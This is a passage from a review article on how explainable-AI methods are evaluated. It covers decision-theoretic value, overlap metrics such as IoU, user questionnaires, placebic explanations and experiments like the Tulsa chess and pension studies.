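The calculation also needs a known true state and a utility function. The researchers determined the state from two blood tests for heart problems, with cut-offs by age. The utility function is cruder, because it assigns the same 0.5 to a healthy patient spared a biopsy and a sick one whose disease goes undetected. Where the utility is uncertain, they suggest repeating the calculation for many thresholds and taking the lowest value. That value is zero for the invented patients, as the first and last rows of the *ε* table show, and for any signal that leaves some doubt about every patient. Repeating the calculation is more useful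 for comparing two signals, because a signal that does better at every threshold is better whatever the utility.

Sometimes nobody can write down the right utility function. A reader of Hullman's blog post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. That decision would be worse by the counsellor's measure, but perhaps not by her own. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover explanations that matter because someone has specified the decision wrongly.

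Images are harder to handle because no two X-rays are identical. An agent who learned the outcome for each film separately would get a perfect score on those films and learn nothing about new ones. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar films into clusters, and accept a grouping only if the agent's score on new films is no more than 0.01 below its score on the films it learned from. The clusters lose detail, so a radiologist who sees the whole film could in principle beat the calculated maximum. A doctor who also examines the patient could too. They advise researchers to show participants the coarsened signals instead of the full films in experiments that use this maximum. That would keep the mathematics valid, but participants would no longer be doing a radiologist's normal job.

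Finally, the researchers simulated doctors' biopsy decisions in the medical example with a rule that turned eight findings from radiology reports, such as an enlarged heart, into a yes or no. In another example, about auditing language models, a language model stood in for the human auditor. The paper's analyses of published experiments on fake reviews and sentiment used decisions by real people.

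### Testing the idea on house prices

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the complementary value to design an explanation, which they tested in an experiment. They asked 421 people in the United States to guess the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. They labeled two of the features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them. The experiment used two AIs, one with all six features and one with only the four readable ones, and both had an average error of about 14%.

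One group of participants saw only the prediction, and a second also saw SHAP scores. A third group saw SHAP scores with highlights on the features that gave the AI information missing from earlier participants' guesses. The table shows how far errors fell, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

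Ordinary SHAP scores made almost no difference. The highlights helped by about one point when the AI had information that people lacked, and hurt by about one point when it had little to add. The researchers built this difference into the task and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

Errors fell by about six points even without an explanation, which is more than the complementary value the researchers had calculated for either AI's predictions (4.6 and 2.0 points). As with the doctor who chose the wrong patients, this is probably because the calculation starts from an ideal reader of people's guesses, who would already have corrected any regular errors in them. The participants still had those errors to correct.

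The same paper analyzes the chest X-rays again, using the text of radiologists' reports instead of simulated decisions. Each of five image models had information about the blood test results that the reports lacked, and vice versa. An explanation that showed radiologists the model's extra information could therefore help, at least in theory.

### Grading research by the actions it leads to

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser standard for interpretability, the field that studies how AI models work. It calls research actionable if the insights inform or guide actions with a purpose outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. These people may be doctors or regulators, but many are developers who want to fix a model.

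They grade research on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, ranging from a vague remark that it could help with safety to full instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. Proposals for checking scientific models before trusting their predictions can be concrete but untested. A study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters scores high on both.

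Under this definition, an action "ideally" leads to an improvement but doesn't have to. The heatmap that prompted 20 extra biopsies and lowered the doctor's score would therefore count as actionable, and only a test of the outcomes would reveal the harm. Orgad and colleagues ask for such tests, including studies of whether explanations improve people's decisions. But they also want explanations to be understandable, and suggest measuring this by agreement with experts' concepts or, for lay people, by plausibility. Coherence then counts as evidence of actionability. The heatmap of flowers around a bee would score badly by this measure, although a developer could act on it.

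Judging research by whether it is actionable could hurt exploratory work. David Bau, a researcher in the field, has defended curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that actionability should be a yardstick for the field, and that they don't expect every paper to be actionable. One of their examples is a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which found that some layers of a language model work like a memory that stores values under keys. The paper recommended no action, but other researchers later used the idea to edit facts inside models.

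The reply is reasonable, but it may fail in practice. Orgad and colleagues also want actionability to become a core criterion for evaluating research, and reviewers tend to apply a criterion to every paper they review. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer object that they were not actionable enough. The 2021 paper would have scored low on both dimensions when it came out.

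Hullman objects that a checklist of this kind leaves too much unspecified. If explanations fail to help on a "concrete task", researchers can't tell whether the explanations were poor or the task left no room for improvement. Participants may also have pursued a different goal from the one the researchers scored. Hullman wants researchers to state the actions, states, signals and scoring rule in advance and to tell participants how they will be scored, but accepts that the choice of decision problem remains subjective. This would make tests of finished methods much easier to interpret. It would not have helped anyone judge the 2021 paper, because nobody yet knew which decisions the paper would improve.

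## Scores computed without asking anyone

Researchers often score coherence without consulting anyone who will read the explanation. They start from an annotation, a record of the parts of an input that somebody considers relevant, such as a radiologist's outline of the diseased area on an X-ray. A program then measures how closely the explanation matches the annotation. This is cheap and fast. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge.

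### Matching a heatmap to an outline

A common measure is intersection over union (IoU). If *H* is the set of squares that the heatmap highlights and *R* is the set that the radiologist outlined, then

IoU = |*H* ∩ *R*| / |*H* ∪ *R*|.

The result is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no square in common.

Suppose a heatmap gives each of 16 squares on a film a score from 0 to 1, and the radiologist has outlined the four squares in bold:

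| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | **0.6** | **0.8** | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | **0.4** | **0.7** | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A threshold determines which squares count as highlighted. With a threshold of 0.5, *H* contains B2, C2, D2 and C3. Three of these are inside the outline, and the two sets together cover five squares, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.75, only C2 and D2 remain, and the IoU falls to 1/5 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.35, B3 is highlighted too, and the IoU rises to 4/5 = 0.8. Some researchers count a heatmap as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, so this one would pass with a threshold of 0.35 or 0.5 but fail with 0.75.

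The pointing game needs no threshold. It counts a hit if the highest-scoring point lies inside the outline, and a method's accuracy is its share of hits over many images. Here the highest score is in D2, just outside the outline, so the heatmap counts as a miss even though it covers most of the correct area.

The same calculation works for words. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) highlights as many words as people had marked on average in the same dataset, then calculates the IoU. *ferret* (2022), a software package for testing explanations of text models, also calculates precision (the share of highlighted words that people marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the explanation highlights). It can combine precision and recall over many thresholds to avoid relying on one. The package *EvalxNLP* (2025) uses the same measures. *Enhancing Understanding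 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* extends the approach to combinations of words. It compares the pairs of words or phrases that a method links with the pairs that people linked, which might include "not" and "good".

If annotators rank the inputs, researchers can compare their ranking with the explanation's using a rank correlation. Spearman's version is *ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of inputs and *d* is the difference between an input's two ranks. If a doctor ranks four lab values 1, 2, 3, 4 and the explanation ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, then *ρ* = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Swapping the bottom two instead would also give 0.8, though the doctor would probably mind a mistake at the top more.

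For written explanations, measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. A text can therefore score well even if it contradicts the reference. For example, "the left lung is not cloudy" contains every word of "the left lung is cloudy."

### What a match shows

A high score shows that an explanation agrees with the annotator, but it may still not fit what the reader knows. Researchers can narrow this gap by having the same people mark the relevant regions and judge the explanations. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of seven artworks that they considered relevant to a label such as "Virgin Mary", and then ranked seven saliency maps for each artwork.

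Researchers also reuse annotations that people made for other purposes. A box around a dog in a photo records where the dog is, but not what makes it a husky. A map can also match an annotation by luck. The radiologist's outline in the grid covers the four central squares, so a program that highlighted the centre of every film would get a perfect IoU without running the model. *Unifying VXAI* lists this among the known weaknesses of annotation-based scores.

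Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found a similar problem in methods that researchers were already using (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). One of their tests replaces a trained model's parameters with random numbers, which destroys what the model has learned. A faithful map should then change, but some methods produced maps that did not depend on the model. Such a map could still match an outline well.

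Researchers can test directly whether an explanation is faithful if they know what the model relies on. To arrange this, they can generate artificial data in which only certain features determine the label. If a model then classifies new cases almost perfectly, it has probably learned to use those features, and a faithful explanation should show them. This inference can fail if the data allow more than one way to get the right answer.

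*Unifying VXAI* cites a recommendation to score explanations only where the model is right and confident, so that the model's mistakes don't count against the explanation method. This is sensible for comparing methods, but it leaves out the cases in which a doctor most needs a warning. Evaluators who look only at correct predictions can't tell whether wrong ones get odd-looking explanations more often.

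### Agreement between explanation methods

When no annotations exist, researchers sometimes compare an explanation with the output of another method they already trust, often SHAP. Nauta and colleagues classify this as a test of coherence because it checks an explanation against expectations. But these expectations come from another program rather than from what people know.

Suppose the pneumonia software relies on the metal marker at the edge of the film, and LIME and SHAP both give the marker the highest score. The methods agree and are faithful to the model, but a radiologist will find the explanation absurd. Now suppose two other methods only trace the outlines of the lungs. They also agree, and the radiologist may find their maps sensible, but the maps reveal nothing about the model.

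Methods can also agree because they make the same mistake. LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered versions of the input. If these are unlike anything the model was trained on, its responses could mislead both methods. *Unifying VXAI* cites a warning by Kumar and colleagues that checking one method against another can spread shared biases and gives little evidence that either is correct.

Disagreement between methods is more informative than agreement, because if two methods give contradictory answers to the same question about the same prediction, at least one is wrong. Researchers have found such conflicts, though some arise because the methods define influence differently.

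### Rules from the field

In some fields, people know how an input should affect the output and can write this down as a rule. A lender might require that a credit score never fall as income rises. Under this monotonicity rule, the score *f* must satisfy *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′) whenever applicant *x*′ has a higher income than applicant *x* and is otherwise identical. David Martens and colleagues, who worked on credit scoring, called a model's agreement with this kind of domain knowledge "justifiability".

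A program can test whether a higher income ever lowers the credit score by raising each applicant's income in steps. If the score goes from 640 to 655 and then drops to 648, the model fails the test. Developers can also choose a type of model that can't fail it.

This checks the model directly, without an explanation. The sign of the income score in an explanation is a less reliable check, because SHAP measures contributions relative to an average prediction. A low income will usually get a negative score even if the model follows the rule.

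A rule can catch errors that past data would not reveal. The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk had learned this from real records, so more records of the same kind would have confirmed it. A rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk would have exposed the problem. But a rule based on a mistaken belief would count a correct model as wrong. A model can also satisfy every rule and still rely on the metal marker, if nobody wrote a rule about it.

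### Training a model to match annotations

Developers can also use annotations while they are training the model. In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed a way to make models "right for the right reasons". An annotator marks inputs that should not matter, such as the corner of the film with the metal marker. In simplified form, training then minimises

prediction error + *λ* × Σ(*mᵢ* × *gᵢ*)²,

where *mᵢ* is 1 if the annotator marked input *i* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient *gᵢ* is the rate at which the model's output changes with that input, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

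The gradient is a property of the model, so this penalty changes the model and not only the picture. But it controls only how the model responds to small changes. Suppose the software estimates a 20% risk whenever the brightness of the corner is below 0.3 and an 80% risk whenever it is above 0.7, with the estimate rising in between. If every training film has a brightness of either 0 (no marker) or 1 (marker), the gradient and the penalty are zero on all of them, even though the marker raises the estimated risk by 60 percentage points.

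Another approach trains a model to produce the explanation a person would give. Nauta and colleagues found such training in 6% of the 312 papers they reviewed. The training may not change what the prediction is based on. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the film review, the model highlighted "disappointed" but had relied on "Iran". *Unifying VXAI* also describes experiments in which researchers slightly changed a model's parameters to alter its explanations while keeping its predictions nearly the same.

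So once training has optimised the IoU, it is no longer an independent check, and a higher score could mean that the model has improved or only that its explanations have. To find out which, developers can remove the marker from the films and see whether the predictions change, or test the model on films from a hospital that doesn't use markers.

### How often researchers use these scores

A third of the 312 papers reviewed by Nauta and colleagues gave only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. This is an informal test of coherence that relies on the researchers' own judgement, and they may have picked the best examples. Another 58% (181 papers) reported some quantitative evaluation. Of these, 73 measured only one of the review's twelve properties, often coherence, and 56 measured two. The share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020,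 while quantitative evaluation became slightly more common.

*Unifying VXAI*, whose searches ran until January 2025, covers 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations without people, and sorts them into 41 groups of similar metrics. Twelve groups bear on plausibility, and 18 are mainly about faithfulness. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with an answer key, which came from human annotations in 69 publications and from artificial data in 50. These figures don't measure how often other researchers use the metrics, so they can't show whether practice has improved since 2020.

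Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a much lower rate of testing with people than Nauta and colleagues. They searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", then reviewed the 253 that remained by hand. They found that only 128 papers, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations with people. They did not count comparing explanations with human annotations as such a test.

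The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that described its user study only in the main text. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of every paper, but they covered only twelve leading conferences. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true share were ten times their figure, 93% of papers would still lack such a test. Some of the tests they found were weak, with yes-or-no questions such as whether participants thought the method was explainable.

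All nine people interviewed for *ExCritique* (2026), a tool for examining AI-generated explanations, said that automated metrics and judges were becoming a common choice. Several questioned what the scores meant, and one called "making sense of the score" the most important issue. There is rarely an agreed threshold for a good explanation, so an IoU of 0.6 has no clear meaning on its own.

### Computed substitutes for usefulness

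Researchers have far fewer ways to compute whether an explanation is useful. Nauta and colleagues found two papers with simulated users, including the one that introduced LIME. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues declared some features untrustworthy and assumed that users would not want a model to rely on them. They then tested whether explanations revealed which predictions depended on those features. In another, they planted misleading features to produce pairs of classifiers that looked equally accurate during development, although one in each pair did worse on new data. The simulated user had to use the explanations to pick the better classifier.

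A simulated user has an exact list of the bad features and checks every explanation against it. Its success shows that the explanations contain enough information to make the choice, but a busy doctor might not notice that information.

Other researchers train a second program to predict the correct label from the explanation alone. An explanation that only repeats the model's prediction would pass this test whenever the model was right. Some researchers estimate how hard it would be to make the changes a counterfactual suggests.

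*Unifying VXAI* excludes a test in which word scores from an explanation helped a second program classify documents, because the test measures usefulness for another task instead of the quality of the explanation. This is a reasonable way to organise a review, but a developer who chose metrics only from the review's list could overlook whether the explanations help anyone decide.

### Whether the scores predict what people do

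Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, compared computed scores with people's decisions. They showed 320 lay people photos with an AI's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from one of two attribution methods. The researchers calculated IoU, pointing-game accuracy and a related score for the heatmaps, using hand-drawn boxes around the objects. All three scores correlated poorly with how accurate people were with the AI's help.

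The boxes mark the true object, so the researchers could calculate the scores only for photos that the AI had labelled correctly, where the right response was always to accept the label. The correlations therefore can't show whether the scores predict how well people catch the AI's mistakes.

Another group in the experiment saw heatmaps from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object in a photo and has no access to the classifier. On photos of everyday objects and animals, including some that the researchers had altered to fool the AI, this group was right 72.1% of the time. People with heatmaps from GradCAM, a popular attribution method, were right 72.6% of the time, and people with no heatmap 72.4%. So a map with no information about the model worked about as well as a real explanation, and neither helped. People did best, at 76.1%, when they saw three similar photos with the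 same label. An overlap score can't grade that kind of explanation, because the similar photos don't highlight anything. In a harder task with dog breeds, though, people did worse with the similar photos than without them.

In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue that computed checks are enough to evaluate the algorithms that generate counterfactuals, because earlier studies have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. They accept that a correct explanation may be useless for a particular task, and they still want researchers to test with real users how explanations are presented.

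A later experiment casts doubt on this. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They combined ratings of accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction into one score and compared it with seven common metrics. Several measured how much the counterfactual changed, and others measured how realistic it was, for example by its distance from the five most similar cases in the training data.

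Only one of the seven metrics correlated significantly with people's ratings across all 85 counterfactuals, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the altered case is to examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value. People preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but for obesity they rated counterfactuals higher when they changed more of the features important to the model's predictions. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings.

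Combining the metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with several kinds of statistical model, and on average even the best kind predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the mean rating every time. Each topic had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, so the experiment could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a topic and may have missed weaker ones. The raters were lay people, and a cardiologist might have judged the heart disease examples differently.

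## What people say about explanations

Liedeker and colleagues compared computed metrics with people's ratings of counterfactuals and treated the ratings as the standard. Ratings at least come from people who have read the explanation, but a high rating may mean only that they liked it. Before using ratings as evidence that explanations help, researchers need to know what the questions measure and whether higher ratings predict better decisions.

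### The questionnaires

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) contains two questionnaires that other researchers often recommend. One of them, the Explanation Goodness Checklist, is for independent researchers or experts who judge an explanation without having used the system. One of its seven yes-or-no items counts an explanation as "actionable" if "it helps me know how to use" the tool. This is a narrow sense of the word, because a doctor could learn from an explanation how to operate the pneumonia software and still not know whether to treat the patient.

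On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, people who have worked with the system rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation "is useful to my goals" and "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. Neither questionnaire has an item about fit with what the reader already knows, even though XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a toolkit page offering the checklist to researchers, describes good explanations as "plausible and internally consistent".

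To validate the satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, whether each of nine draft statements was essential for measuring satisfaction, merely useful or unnecessary. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the researchers dropped it. Agreement scores for different groups of raters ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, against a recommended minimum of 0.50. The researchers then calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items:

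*α* = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ*σᵢ*² / *σ*²),

where *k* is the number of items, *σᵢ*² is the variance of the ratings on item *i* and *σ*² is the variance of people's total scores. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the totals vary a lot and *α* approaches 1. The scale's *α* was 0.86, which is good by the usual conventions. This shows that the items have something in common, but it can't show what. Eight differently worded statements that an explanation is pleasant to read would also have a high *α*.

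Finally, eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology. One bad explanation was that phones give good directions because they "have really accurate maps on them". The good explanations got higher ratings, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant (*p* < .08). Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their results support only the weaker claim that people probably rate a clear explanation differently from a deliberately poor one. None of the raters had to make a decision. In the same paper, Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to better understanding, and so to better performance.

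Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, come closer to measuring coherence. Their System Causability Scale has ten statements, including "I was able to use the explanations with my knowledge base." Users rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. "Causability" is their word for how well an explanation gives someone a causal understanding.

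Holzinger and colleagues illustrate the scale with one doctor's ratings of a heart disease risk calculator. The ratings added up to 43 out of 50, a score of 0.86, although the doctor was neutral about the statement on prior knowledge. A doctor could give that statement the lowest rating and all the others the highest, and the score would be 0.92. The total is therefore a poor measure of coherence, and researchers who care about coherence need to report that item separately.

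The paper includes no validation study. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality Grounded in Psychometric Theory* (2024), which introduces a competing questionnaire, objects that nobody had tested the reliability of this scale or others like it, and that they depend on the quality of the older scales they borrow from. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, have since checked the content of an Italian version and interviewed users about its wording.

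Researchers still use the scale. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports scores from experts and treats 0.68 as average. That number seems to come from the System Usability Scale, the older questionnaire that Holzinger and colleagues adapted, which has an average score of about 68 out of 100. But usability scores start at 0, while causability scores start at 0.2 (10/50). Answers as favourable as those behind a usability score of 68 would give a causability score of about 0.74, so an explanation that scores 0.70 may look better than average when it isn't.

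A simpler approach is to ask experts whether they would use what a model has learned. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) did this in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* and found early evidence that coherence affects the answer. They had a program learn medical rules from data, for example to screen for dementia. In one version, they required each factor to change the prediction in the direction that medical knowledge implies, much like the rule that a higher income must never lower a credit score. Experts were on average more willing to use the rules from this version, which were at least as accurate as the others. However, the experts only stated their willingness and did not make decisions with the rules.

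### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers can test whether people's ratings of explanations depend on content by giving them placebic (empty) explanations. The term comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, 93% if they were given the empty reason that the person had to make copies, and 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush. When the request was larger, 24% agreed with no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. Langer and colleagues proposed that people consider the content of a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

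Eiband and colleagues repeated the idea in a small 2019 study of an app that recommended healthy food. Placebic explanations increased people's trust in the app about as much as real ones did. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises several later experiments with more mixed results. Liu found that placebic explanations increased trust when people believed they came from a human, but not when they believed they came from a machine. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave placebic explanations, which could not have helped them spot its mistakes, than when it gave none.

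A placebic explanation is also coherent, at least in the sense that nothing in it contradicts what the reader knows. Comparing it with an informative explanation therefore varies usefulness while both explanations still look sensible.

### Two experiments on learning from an AI

Shymanski, Brue and Sen, at the University of Tulsa, made this comparison twice. In both experiments, "actionable" explanations were ones meant to teach.

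The first experiment, which Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) describe in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used two chess tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once, and in a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Participants tried up to ten practice puzzles and then five test puzzles without help. When they made a wrong move during practice, an AI assistant recommended the best one. One group received only the recommendation. A second group also received a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", while a third received an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The score for each puzzle was

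1 / √(moves × seconds),

so someone who needed two moves and 32 seconds scored 1/√64 = 0.125.

The second experiment was about Social Security, the US public pension. People can start claiming it at any age from 62 to 70, and they receive larger monthly payments if they wait. The researchers divided 189 people into three groups of 63 and asked them to choose the best claiming ages for imaginary people, given details such as lifespan and marital status. All three groups saw the right answer after each of ten practice scenarios, then completed ten test scenarios. The placebic explanations only restated the answer, for instance that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. The actionable ones gave a reason, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger payments.

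| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: practice score (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess: test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pension: practice error in years (lower is better) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Pension: test error in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both tests, people who had received actionable explanations did significantly better than those who had received placebic ones (*p* = .024 for chess and *p* = .0025 for pensions). They did not do significantly better than people who had received no explanation in either test, though in the pension task their error was about four months smaller (*p* = .0733). They did earn significantly larger bonuses than the group without explanations (*p* = .0362). Each year of error cut the bonus by a quarter, so any error of four years or more earned nothing.

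In chess, the placebic group did significantly better than the group without explanations during practice, but had the lowest average in the test. The researchers suggest that empty explanations gave people confidence but no skill. However, they excluded attempts that people did not finish, that took more than five minutes or that contained more than ten mistakes, which reduced the test data from 371 attempts by 97 people to 208 attempts by 70 people. Some of the excluded attempts were probably careless clicking, but others may have come from people who had not learned the tactic, which is what the test was supposed to detect. The exclusions left about 56% of the attempts in every group, so they did not obviously favour any group, but the pension experiment is still better evidence.

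After the tests, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale. In chess, no rating differed significantly between the groups. Only about 30 people per group answered, so the ratings could have missed a moderate difference.

In the pension experiment, the researchers also tested whether the ratings were equal, which the lack of a significant difference would not show. Satisfaction with the AI agent was the same for placebic and actionable explanations to within half a point (*p* = .048). But two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing. When people rated how much the explanations had helped them, the average was higher for actionable explanations, but the researchers could not show that these ratings differed (*p* = .091) or that they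 were equal (*p* = .416). Test results distinguished the two kinds of explanation and ratings did not, though in a larger experiment, ratings on a well-chosen question might distinguish them too.

People who made smaller errors in the pension test tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (*r* = −0.32 between error and rating). They may have noticed when an explanation had taught them something, or they may have been rating their own success, since they saw their errors and bonuses after each test question, before they filled in the survey.

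### Preferences and mistakes

In both Tulsa experiments the AI's answers were always right, so the results don't show how people respond to bad advice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI judged from a photo of a meal whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four photos of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

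In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task, because it stands in for the decision the AI is meant to support. The task also makes people study the explanation. In the second experiment, participants saw the AI's recommendation, judged the fat content themselves, and could ignore the explanation.

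People trusted and preferred the similar photos in the proxy task, but the ingredient lists when they had to make the decision. Yet in the decision task they recognised the AI's errors better when they saw the photos. For example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and someone who compared the meal with the AI's photos of fries could see what had gone wrong.

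A developer who chose the explanation that people preferred while making decisions would have chosen the one that was worse for catching mistakes. People preferred the photos in the proxy task, but a developer would have had no way of knowing which preferences to believe. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort matters, because people tend to avoid demanding thought even when the stakes are high. They also asked some people to think aloud while deciding, and found that this may have made them think harder than usual.

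This is one reversal, with lay people and two kinds of explanation, so it shows that preferences can mislead but not how often they do. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed its bias.

### How much research relies on ratings

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people used explanations from a real AI model. Fifty of the studies were about supporting decisions, but only 17 of those measured how well people performed the task. Only two of the 82 measured reliance on the AI. Eleven measured satisfaction, always with closed questions such as rating scales. Of the 41 studies that used only quantitative methods, 21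 had 16 participants or fewer.

Studies often used self-reports even to measure understanding, which researchers can test directly. Of the 33 papers in the review that evaluated understanding, only two used questionnaires to find out how users thought the model worked. People tend to overestimate how well they understand things, so asking them whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them.

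Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also separate two properties that definitions of coherence often combine. They found 25 studies that evaluated whether users expected the information in an explanation, and 11 that evaluated whether the information was correct according to the field. For example, an X-ray explanation is incorrect if it labels the wrong part of the lung, and unexpected if it labels everything correctly but attributes the diagnosis to a feature the doctor would not have used.

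Several of the studies linked explanations containing the information people expected to greater trust, confidence and perceived usefulness. In one, participants moved on confidently once the regions the system marked matched the ones they considered important. This confidence is helpful if the doctor and the system are both right, but if they make the same mistake, the doctor has one less reason to look again.

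Outside healthcare, researchers often don't ask people about the explanations. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies from various fields, all of which included explanations. Only 26 measured how useful or satisfying people found the explanations. In the rest, people might have liked the software for other reasons. Only one of the 65 measured something called actionability.

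Most researchers also wrote their own questions. Mangold and colleagues found that only one of 17 questionnaires on the usefulness of explanations had been validated, and only one of 15 on satisfaction. They recommend the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues, the only validated one they know of. Using it would make studies easier to compare, but it would not measure whether decisions had improved.

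### What a rating can measure

Asking readers is the most direct way to find out whether an explanation fits what they already know. The question has to be about that fit specifically, and the total score on a general satisfaction scale is not a good substitute. Readers can also report whether an explanation is confusing or too long.

Actionability is harder to rate than coherence. To know whether an explanation improved a decision, a doctor would have to know what they would have decided without it, and which decision was right. People can still report whether an explanation seems usable. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people were more satisfied with counterfactuals they rated as feasible, trustworthy and complete. Satisfaction can therefore reflect a mistaken belief that the suggested change is possible.

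Sometimes satisfaction is a legitimate aim in itself. Someone choosing a film wants to enjoy the experience, and a bad recommendation does them little harm. In medicine, an accurate tool helps nobody if doctors stop using it because it irritates them. Mangold and colleagues include acceptance and user experience among the goals for systems aimed at people without AI expertise. In the chess paper, Shymanski and colleagues even consider placebic explanations appropriate in some cases. A patient may want brief reassurance that a recommended drug treats their condition, without an explanation of the chemistry.

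That reassurance helps the patient only if the recommendation is right. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) likewise argues that explanations should increase trust and satisfaction only when this is justified. Developers could check this by comparing how people rate explanations when the recommendation is correct and when it is wrong, much as Jin and colleagues suggest for plausibility.

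## Experiments that vary whether the explanation makes sense

Researchers can isolate the effect of coherence by keeping an AI's answers the same and changing only whether its explanations make sense. Some of these experiments measure what people think of the AI, and others measure the decisions they make with it.

### Opinions of the AI

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photos of cats and dogs, each with a label from a pretend classifier. Some students also saw red boxes around features that people use to tell the animals apart, such as the ears and snout. Others saw boxes around the background or a nondescript patch of fur, and the rest saw no boxes. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and first tested them on 14 people to make sure that only the sensible ones looked sensible. Within each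 group, the labels were right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others.

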